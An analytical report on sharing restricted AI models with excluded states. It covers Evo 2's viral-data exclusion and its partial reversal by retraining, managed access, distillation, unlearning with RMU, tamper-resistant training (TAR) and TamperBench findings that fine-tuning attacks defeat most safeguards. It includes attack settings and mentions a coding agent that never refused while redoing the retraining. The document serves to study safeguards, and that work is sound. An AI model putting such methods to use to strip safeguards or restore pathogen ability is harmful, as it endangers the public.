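Evo 2's developers tried to make the model safe to release by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages. Limited-model sharing needs models like this, with complete weights that are free to anyone and training data that omits the most dangerous part of the field.

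The exclusion worked on the model as released. Arc Institute found that it weakened predictions about human viruses, and that testers who tried to get the model to produce proteins of disease-causing viruses got "effectively random" results. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that ESM3, another developer's protein model, also did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers left out viral proteins.

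But a recipient with the weights can add the missing material, much of which is public. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how much ability came back when they trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. One metric was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter in a sequence. A model guessing evenly among four letters has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better.

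On viruses absent from the extra training, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A comparison version given extra training only on bacteriophages scored 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained versions was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although that virus was not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than chance and the retrained one scored 0.59. An existing tool built only for that task scored 0.8.

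*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that recovery depended on how closely the viruses left out of the original training data were related to those in the new data. After less than an hour of training on one H100 chip, the model's predictions for close relatives were as good as those for harmless DNA. For more distant relatives, much longer training improved the predictions by about 20% in one virus family and made no significant difference in another.

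The same researchers tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations on viruses. After about 29 chip-hours of further training, the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Even without further training, the researchers could extract predictions of about the same quality from Evo 2's internal calculations. Apparently the model had learned enough from other organisms' DNA to support some predictions about viruses, even though its developers had filtered them out of its training data.

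A correlation of 0.16 is still poor, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call the recovered ability far too weak for reliable malicious use. All these tests also measured only prediction, and Black and colleagues did not test whether the retrained model could generate working viruses. They point out that an attacker can tolerate more failures than a vaccine developer can.

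So partly undoing the exclusion takes little compute, but the restored capability is of little use for now. The low compute requirement matters more for future sharing. Twenty-nine chip-hours is about 1% of the largest training run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow without reporting. Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. One of Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the work of Black and colleagues using a commercial coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused.

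That experiment is also limited, because the improvement on unseen viruses was again not statistically significant and the engineer could use published material that the original team had lacked. Righetti and colleagues judge the present risk from Evo 2 to be low even after retraining, because other public models already do better on some of the worrying tasks. If a much stronger genome model had the same protection, though, its developers could expect that protection to fail at a similar cost. Filtering has sometimes held up better in language models, so the Evo 2 result doesn't show that it would fail there too.

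The exclusion also makes the model less useful to honest users. A health ministry preparing for an epidemic would want help with the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data. Because plants are eukaryotes, the exclusion also covers crop viruses, which matter a great deal to a country that depends on cassava or maize. The model is still useful for livestock breeding and for work on inherited disease and bacteria.

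### Controlling access to the model

If developers can't build a lasting limit into the weights, they can restrict who gets them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of risk, with looser requirements for hosted access, which the provider can supervise.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
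|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model that nobody has validated by experiment | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one gene-therapy virus to avoid immunity and is unlikely to work on others | Identified users who also have a reason to need it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
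| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and checked against new experiments | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users who also have a reason to need it |

Carter and Butchello would release a full model to everyone only if the tool is at level 1. They raise a tool's level if it applies to many organisms, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or draws on new experimental data. By these criteria Evo 2 belongs at least at level 2, and its laboratory-tested bacteriophages support a higher level. Yet anyone can download it, and Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads from one site alone.

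The framework suits individual scientists better than states. At levels 3 and 4, the licence would forbid users to pass the model on. A university can discipline a researcher who breaks this term, but a developer can do little if a foreign government breaks it, and a later government may not feel bound by it. Checking users is difficult even within science. *BioTIER* (2026) lists obstacles including shared passwords, faked identities, uneven oversight and the difficulty of verifying a person's intentions, as opposed to their identity.

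Tests of legitimacy also tend to favour established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, and asked for flexible criteria and a human reviewer. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can widen access, because a laboratory then doesn't need its own chips or the expertise to run the model. This is true for laboratories that would otherwise have no access, but hosting doesn't assure a state that it could keep using the model after a quarrel with the provider.

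Early programmes have begun with the providers' allies. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-sciences model, to vetted developers and to selected US and allied government partners. One user, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, was applying it to vaccine work on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. People there could benefit greatly from a vaccine even if their governments had no access to the model.

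Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that trusted defenders in such schemes should be chosen by role and competence, and should include scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks. They expect a scientific hierarchy if selection depends on cloud contracts and government connections.

### Controlling data and DNA

Another proposal would restrict access to data instead of models. More than 100 researchers have endorsed rules that would treat a small part of new pathogen data like sensitive health records, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). The scheme has levels from 0 to 4, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that about 1% of biological data would be restricted, mainly data linking a pathogen's sequence to its dangerous properties. Approved researchers could still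 run programs on this data inside a secure facility without taking a copy.

These rules would not have prevented anyone from retraining Evo 2, because the sequences were already public. Their value depends on whether future dangerous abilities need data that does not yet exist, which Righetti and colleagues think is possible. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today, whereas the protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to collect. If dangerous abilities need comparable data, guarding new experimental data would achieve more than guarding any one model. They say they don't know how often this will be the case.

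Data rules could help excluded states or create a new barrier for them. Developers might share models more freely if they knew that recipients lacked the data to make them dangerous. But outbreaks often start in poor countries, whose scientists would then need permission to use data about their own epidemics. The proposal calls on governments to make sure that the rules do not exclude researchers in less wealthy nations.

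DNA screening comes later, when laboratories order DNA. Most order it from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and ask more questions about risky ones. This check works regardless of which AI model, if any, produced the design, but it isn't foolproof. Trump and colleagues cite research in which AI protein-design tools challenged screening software, and early access to those tools helped the software's makers strengthen it.

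Screening DNA orders works better against a lone misuser than against a hostile state, which could make its own DNA. It reduces the danger if a shared model leaks from an honest recipient to a dangerous individual, which is a large part of what worries model holders. Holders could ask recipients to require screening in their own countries in exchange for a model, and that screening would be useful even if the recipient lost control of the model.

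### Defensive cyber models

Computer security has the same overlap, because repairing a program and breaking into it both require finding the flaw first. Justen's idea of giving competitors narrow defensive models runs into this problem, since "defensive" describes how the giver hopes the recipient will use the model.

In 2026, the US company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let about 50 partners use it to look for weaknesses in software. According to Trump and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. If Anthropic had released the weights, anyone who had them could have searched for flaws in other people's systems without reporting what they found.

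Unlike in biology, software makers can often fix a flaw quickly and send the fix to everyone. A state without access to the model still benefits when the makers of its phones and operating systems fix them, much as it can benefit from AlphaFold's public database. These fixes don't cover software that only one country uses, such as its tax or electricity systems. The state would need someone with access to such a model to examine that code, and it may not want a foreign company to do so.

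### Which fields look safe to share

A narrow model's danger depends on whether its own task, or one close to it, could help someone cause serious harm. The table shows how this test applies to the fields discussed so far.

| Field | Harm from the same skill | Reasonable way to share |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Little. Armies use forecasts too, but they already have other sources | Weights |
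| Recognising crop disease in photographs | Very little, since the model identifies damage that is already there | Weights |
| Reading medical images | Little beyond wrong diagnoses and breaches of privacy | Weights |
| Predicting protein structures and interactions | Some, but indirect | Weights in most cases |
| General genome models | Limited today, and likely to grow as models improve | Weights only after testing with the missing data added back |
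| Predicting or designing pathogen traits | Direct | Hosted access for vetted users |
| Finding flaws in software | Direct | Hosted access, or the repairs alone |

The first three are safe because they describe something that already exists, such as a storm or a shadow on a lung, and further training mostly makes them better at describing it. None of them produces designs for new organisms or methods for breaking into computers. Their errors can still hurt people, so they should be tested locally, but that risk is no reason to withhold the weights.

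These judgements apply to tasks, and one subject label can cover very different tasks. A phone app that recognises blight on a potato leaf and a model that predicts which mutations would make the blight worse might both be called "crop disease AI". Software that only reads X-rays belongs in the third row, but MedGemma doesn't, because it is a general language model.

Protein models are a less certain case. Carter and Butchello put a simple interaction predictor at their lowest level, but Google DeepMind treats AlphaFold 3 more cautiously. Anyone can use a version on the company's servers, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. This restriction depends on the company running the model itself.

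An excluded state could therefore keep a good deal of useful AI, especially for farming and routine medicine. It would have much less for epidemics and cyber defence, where a government most wants to be sure nobody can cut off its access in an emergency.

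## Smaller, older and distilled versions

A holder that doesn't want to give away its best general model could share a weaker one instead. The weaker model could still do a wider range of tasks than a weather or X-ray model. An agriculture ministry could use it both to translate leaflets and to repair a database, though it would make more mistakes than a frontier model. The holder could train a small model for the purpose, usually by training it to imitate a large one, or share an old model it has replaced.

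### How a small model learns from a large one

Distillation uses a finished model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next fragment of a text and then learns only which fragment actually came next. A teacher provides more information because it scores every possible fragment, and the scores show which wrong answers were nearly right.

Take the unfinished sentence "The patient has a fever and a stiff neck, which suggests". Suppose the teacher's scores are 6 for "meningitis", 4 for "influenza" and 1 for "arthritis", and ignore all other words. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

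p_k = exp(s_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_j ÷ T)

Here s_k is the score of option k, the sum runs over all the options, and T is a setting called the temperature. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 2, they are 69%, 25% and 6%. The higher temperature makes the teacher's second and third choices more visible to the student.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) recommends training the student on the softened probabilities and the true answers together. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) likewise gives the student's loss, the error that training reduces, as a weighted sum of two parts. A common way to write it is:

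L = (1 − α) × CE(y, p) + α × T² × KL(q_T ‖ p_T)

The first part, the cross-entropy, measures the student's error on the true answer y as minus the logarithm of the probability p that the student gave to that answer. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities p_T are from the teacher's, q_T. It is zero when they match exactly. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. The factor T² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the teacher's influence on the weights by a factor of about T². The 2015 paper uses a cross-entropy for the second part too, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

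An untrained student might give each of the three words a probability of one third. If "meningitis" is correct, the student's cross-entropy is 1.10. At a temperature of 2, its divergence from the teacher is 0.33, or 1.33 after multiplying by T². With α at 0.5, the loss is 1.21. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss.

This method needs the teacher's scores, which the holder has. Someone who sees only the teacher's finished answers can still fine-tune a student on them, but the student learns less from each word.

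### What the student gains and loses

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it distilled from its larger closed model, Muse Spark. The news site Verdict reports that the training had three phases. In the first, Muse Glimmer learned to match Muse Spark's scores on a similar mixture of data. The second added longer texts and more examples of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. The third combined ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which Muse Glimmer wrote its own answers and Muse Spark's probabilities were used to correct them.

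The resulting model is capable for its size. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* compares it with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The last three rows come from tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which Meta used to judge whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

| Test (% score) | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
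|---|---|---|---|
| Using outside tools (MCP Atlas) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 |
| Biology (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 |
| Biology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 |

Meta compares the student with rival models, not with its teacher, so these scores don't show how much ability was lost in distillation. Some shortfall is normal. The 2015 paper notes that a small model typically can't match the teacher's probabilities exactly, which is one reason to train it on the true answers as well.

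Comparisons between other models give a rough idea of where a small model falls short. MedGemma 27B, which was partly distilled from a larger model other than o3, came close to o3 on standard medical questions but fell far behind on the hardest ones. A likely explanation is that a small model can learn common facts and ways of reasoning because they recur throughout the training data, but its fewer weights leave less room for rare knowledge.

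The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0, the smaller GPT-5 mini 145.6 and the smallest version, GPT-5 nano, 141.0. These scores suggest how much less capable the smaller versions are, regardless of how OpenAI made them.

### Why size and age are blunt limits

A general model's useful and dangerous abilities mostly weaken together, so a holder can't remove only the dangerous ones by choosing a smaller version. A smaller model that is worse at finding the fault in a hospital's booking system will usually also be worse at finding a way to break into it. The United States accepted a similar trade-off in hardware when it let Nvidia sell China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip.

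Developers have some influence over which abilities are weakened most. Muse Glimmer beat Gemma 4 by more than 20 points at using tools but scored lower on all three biology tests. Its agent-heavy training may explain the difference. If so, a holder could distil mainly the skills it wanted to share, although these scores don't measure whether the model would stay weaker at biology after fine-tuning on biology texts.

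A treaty that permitted any model below 30 billion weights would also permit stronger models each year, because small models keep improving. GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scores 146.2 on Epoch AI's index, five points more than GPT-5 nano scored seven months earlier. It also scores higher than o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the end of 2024, which scores 142.8. The error ranges overlap, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the two nano models are the same size. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar trend more generally, with models small enough for a consumer graphics card matching frontier performance within a year or less.

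The same small model can also do more when its user gives it tools or lets it reason for longer. A model with web search can look up facts it doesn't know, and one that is bad at arithmetic can write a short program to do the sum. Muse Glimmer's users can choose how long it reasons before answering, and Meta recommends the longer settings for complex problems and coding. An evaluator who tested it with short reasoning and no tools would underestimate what a recipient could do with it.

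A model's file can be made smaller with little loss of capability. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer's weights to about four bits each, which reduced the language model to 17 gigabytes, small enough for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. By Meta's measurements, the model lost only 1% of its accuracy, averaged over 15 tests.

Meta inferred, without measuring directly, that Muse Glimmer's risks in cyberattacks and loss of control were moderate or lower, because the model is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had that rating. This inference is reasonable when the teacher's risk is within the acceptable range. It would not work if the teacher had a high rating, because a student weaker than a dangerous model can still be dangerous. A holder distilling from a frontier model with strong cyber skills would have to test the student directly, with tools and after fine-tuning.

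Sharing older models has similar problems. An old model was once at the frontier, and although its weights stay the same, users find better tools and prompts for it. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. It could still turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, and it did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

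The argument for sharing older models is that the delay gives developers time to prepare for misuse. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better chips and algorithms make a given level of ability cheaper to reach each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can then reach that level, while the biggest spenders use the same improvements to move further ahead. If these leading developers are usually the first to discover a dangerous ability, they have time to prepare before it spreads, for instance by using their best models to find and fix software flaws. By the time they share the older model, attacks that use it may no longer work.

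Delaying the release of a model's capabilities works only where defences can catch up. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have the better model. Vaccines take far longer to distribute than browser updates, so a one-year delay that might be enough for cyber skills could be far too short for pathogen design.

How much an excluded state loses by using an older model depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a newer one hardly helps. A ministry that wants to sort letters or digitise land records may find last year's model as good as this year's. In trading, law or cyber defence, however, the result depends on who has the better system, so the owner of an older model may lose to an opponent with a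 newer one.

### How far behind a useful version can be

A shared version adds general ability only if it is better than the open-weight models that a state can already download. The distance between the best closed model and the best open-weight one therefore sets the useful range. Two of Epoch's estimates give a quick calculation. It puts frontier progress at about 15 index points a year, and in May 2026 it found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months:

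15 points a year × 4/12 of a year = 5 points

By this estimate, a version more than about five points behind the frontier would offer little beyond a free download.

Epoch measured the gap directly and found a larger one, averaging 8 points between January and May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Part of the difference comes from how Epoch measures the lag. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model even if the closed model scores slightly higher, as long as the difference isn't significant. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months, or 7.5 points at a rate of 15 points a year. Five points is therefore a cautious limit, and a version about eight points behind would on average only match the best open-weight model.

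OpenAI's older models show how quickly a release can fall behind open-weight models. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. If OpenAI had then offered a state the weights of an earlier release, that release would have had to score above 151.6 to outscore a model the state could already download.

| Shared model | Released | Index score | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Compared with Kimi K2.6 |
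|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 ahead |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 | 4.5 | 2.1 ahead |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.7 | 8.5 | 1.9 behind |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 8.2 | 1.6 behind |

Even GPT-5.2's lead is well within the margin of error. If the best open-weight score also rose by 15 points a year, it would pass GPT-5.2's score in less than two months and GPT-5.4's in under four. At that rate, Justen's suggestion of sharing models one to three generations old would work only if a "generation" meant a few months and the holder kept sending replacements.

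The calculation assumes that progress is steady, although it comes in jumps as new models are released. It also assumes that the index is a fair measure of what the recipient needs, but a state may care more about performance in one local language than about the many tests behind the score. Epoch adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. Both points suggest that the true gap, and so the useful range, is somewhat wider than eight points.

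The range also depends on developers continuing to release strong open-weight models. If they stopped, it would grow by about 15 points with each year of frontier progress, and older closed models would become valuable gifts. There was no sign of this by May, when open-weight models lagged the frontier by only slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. OpenAI has since moved on to a newer frontier model (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*), so a holder would have to repeat the calculation with current scores.

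A model's lag in months doesn't measure its gap in ability. The same pattern appears in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses a different scale. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60. A holder choosing a version to share should therefore compare scores directly instead of counting months.

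A smaller, older or distilled version is useful only if it is better than the models anyone, including criminals, can already download. Limits on size and age don't target harmful abilities, so a useful version is probably also better than those models at harmful tasks. A version that is no better than them adds little danger, but also little benefit. For example, Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, outscored Muse Glimmer on all three biology tests, so anyone looking for that help already had a better source.

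Open-weight models may take longer to catch up with a closed model in cyber skills than in general ability. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten, and Epoch's October estimate was six to seven. CAISI, its US counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. If the lag is longer in cyber skills, a five-month-old closed model could be about as useful overall as an open-weight one and still be better at breaking into computers. These estimates use different tests and dates, so the difference is uncertain, but a holder should check it before assuming that a model is safe to share because open-weight models match its general ability.

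### Weaker models that developers already give away

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private. But several developers release a weaker open-weight model alongside a stronger closed one, which shares a limited model without a treaty or a chosen recipient.

OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open model scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, nine points below GPT-5. It was five points below an open-weight Qwen model from the previous month, so by the calculation above it offered no new general ability. Its advantage was efficiency. Ruiz and Patel, who work for IBM, which sells access to the model, report in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* that it runs on a single H100 chip and that the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of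 memory. For a state with few chips, the relevant comparison is with free models that its own machines can run, and a small model may do much better in that comparison.

Google follows the same pattern. It released the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two months earlier, was available only through Google's service. Meta at first kept Muse Spark closed and released the weights of a related model, Muse Glimmer. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. This suggests that a developer's view of what is safe to release can change within months.

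These releases show that companies will share weaker general models, at least when they see a commercial reason to. They also make such a model harder to offer as a diplomatic concession, because the recipient can already download one for free. To offer more than that, the holder would need to share a version within the useful range or supply what a download lacks, such as chips, training for local staff, adaptation to local languages and a promise of updates.

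### Copying through answers

A holder that shares only a small model and keeps the large one on its own computers still lets people see the large one's answers, which anyone can use as training data. Research from 2026 suggests that even the safeguarded outputs of a strong model can help train a less restricted one. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation of their models, according to Ars Technica.

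This makes a model's small size less of a limit. A state that received a small model and also paid for ordinary hosted access to a frontier model could train the small model on the frontier model's outputs, although the small model's size would still restrict how much it could learn. The state wouldn't need much hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning a small set of added weights takes one H100 chip, and that retraining all of Muse Glimmer's weights takes eight. The larger setup is half the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare their hardware.

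## Removing abilities from a finished model

Shrinking a model weakens it at nearly everything. A holder that worries mainly about pathogens or cyberattacks might prefer to remove only the dangerous knowledge from a strong general model, so that a ministry can still use it for translation, programming and tutoring. An excluded state would probably find this version the easiest to accept, because so little seems to be missing. The limit on its abilities is also the hardest to check, because a model can fail to answer a dangerous question for different reasons.

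### Refusing, hiding and lacking

Late in training, developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights.

Unlearning is meant to go further than training a model to refuse. An unlearned model gives wrong or meaningless answers about a removed subject, even when a prompt gets past its refusals. But its weights may still contain most of what the original model used to answer, in which case the knowledge is hidden by a small later change that keeps it from reaching the output. Knowledge is absent only if the model never learned it or the developers destroyed every trace that would help someone recover it.

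Asking a model questions can't show whether knowledge is absent or only hidden. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with two small language models of 100 million weights each. They trained one on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and the other on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. When they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, using models that were supposed to add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

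The experiment also suggests a way to check whether knowledge has been removed. An evaluator can try to teach it back, which researchers call a relearning attack, and compare the model's progress with that of a model that never had the knowledge. For a holder about to give away weights, this is much more relevant than testing the model without further training.

### Scrambling what the model computes

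*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the best-known method for unlearning dangerous knowledge and the standard test for it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid giving instructions for an attack, the questions cover knowledge one step away from the real hazard, such as a laboratory technique that someone would need first. A low score therefore suggests that a model couldn't help much with an attack, but a model could score high without being able to plan one.

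The method is now called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). As a text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer works on. RMU needs a set of hazardous texts to forget and a set of ordinary texts to retain. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts, which one can write as:

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c × r‖² + λ × ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

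Here h is the activations at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the original model's activations at the same layer. The vector r is a random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and λ sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The first term shrinks as the activations on hazardous text move closer to a meaningless target, which gives the later layers no useful input. The second term shrinks as the activations on ordinary text get closer to those of the original model.

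Suppose there are only two activations, and a hazardous sentence gives (2, 1) while the random target is (−3, 4). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between them, which starts at 25 + 9 = 34. An ordinary sentence adds to the loss only if these weight changes also move its activations.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. They gave the original and the unlearned version the same further training on hazardous subjects. After 125 updates, the original scored 65.4% on the WMDP biology questions and the unlearned version scored 34.8%. On the cybersecurity questions, the scores were 43.8% and 32.5%. They set up the comparison so that every protected version kept at least 95% of the original's general usefulness.

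That limit seems to hold, but the attack was mild. It used 2,000 examples, 16 per update, and only one fairly low learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates on their own small models and counted the most successful. Under that attack, models unlearned with RMU quickly regained their Korean or multiplication. A state that wanted the knowledge would also search for a good learning rate.

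Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights. They reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple programs reading the activations could recover the targeted knowledge, but neither test changes the weights. A holder also can't tell whether the knowledge is recoverable by inspecting the weights, because, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes, RMU's changes are not interpretable.

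The damage to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology depends on how closely that knowledge is related to the removed material. RMU can lower the WMDP biology score without greatly reducing the score on MMLU, a broad exam across dozens of subjects, but an average over so many subjects can hide a loss in one of them. The WMDP questions cover engineering viral vectors, which gene therapists use, and laboratory tests of a virus's properties, which vaccine developers use. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning such material may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that RMU disturbs activations without regard to which features carry the dangerous knowledge, which is a problem where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

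An excluded state would thus lose help in the same places as with Evo 2, in epidemics above all, while keeping nearly everything else.

### Practising against future fine-tuning

If fine-tuning is the threat, developers can include it in the training of the safeguard. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, known as TAR. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats a cycle. The developers let a simulated attacker fine-tune the model for some steps, measure how well the safeguard has survived, and then change the weights from before the attack so that the next attack achieves less. In symbols:

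L(θ) = average over attacks a of R(a(θ)) + λ × K(θ)

The weights are θ, and a(θ) are the weights after attack a. R measures how far the safeguard has failed after the attack, and K measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost. Researchers call the simulated attack the inner loop and the correction the outer loop.

When the developers simply rewarded the model for making the attacker's error large, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but stayed low in the later ones. This met the training target but would hardly delay a patient attacker. The developers changed the measure to avoid this problem, but they can still simulate only some attacks, for a limited number of steps, and a recipient can choose others.

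Developers' own figures don't reliably show how well such methods work. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outsiders tested the defences, the best withstood several hundred steps.

### TamperBench as a common yardstick

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that researchers could compare safeguards under the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added safeguards, including TAR. The team subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, some with malicious intent and some with harmless intent, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack.

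The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on the MMLU-Pro exam, because careless fine-tuning can ruin a model's general abilities. Without this requirement, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that complied with harmful requests but was of little use.

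All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among those with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special safeguard, the worst scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar or higher scores, which suggests that larger models are no more resistant to these attacks.

TAR did best of the five protected versions, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the model without TAR. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers. CRL, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal handling of harmful content, kept the MMLU-Pro score at about 45% but lowered the worst score only to 0.87.

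The team itself also applied seven safeguards to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average harmfulness across malicious attacks and the safeguards' drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Harmfulness after malicious attacks | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two | Very large in the version its developers released |
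| CRL | Within 0.04 of the unprotected score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Almost none in the version its developers released |
| Booster | Same as CRL | 14 points of MMLU-Pro on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or 8 after tuning |
| RSN-Tune and SDD | Same as CRL | No figure given |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro down to 7–9%, from 38–46% |

The safeguards did better against a weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training stopped after 64 steps. With tuned settings, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a ministry whose training data accidentally included some harmful examples. Against the full attack, no setting of Booster or of a variant of TAR kept the score below 0.82.

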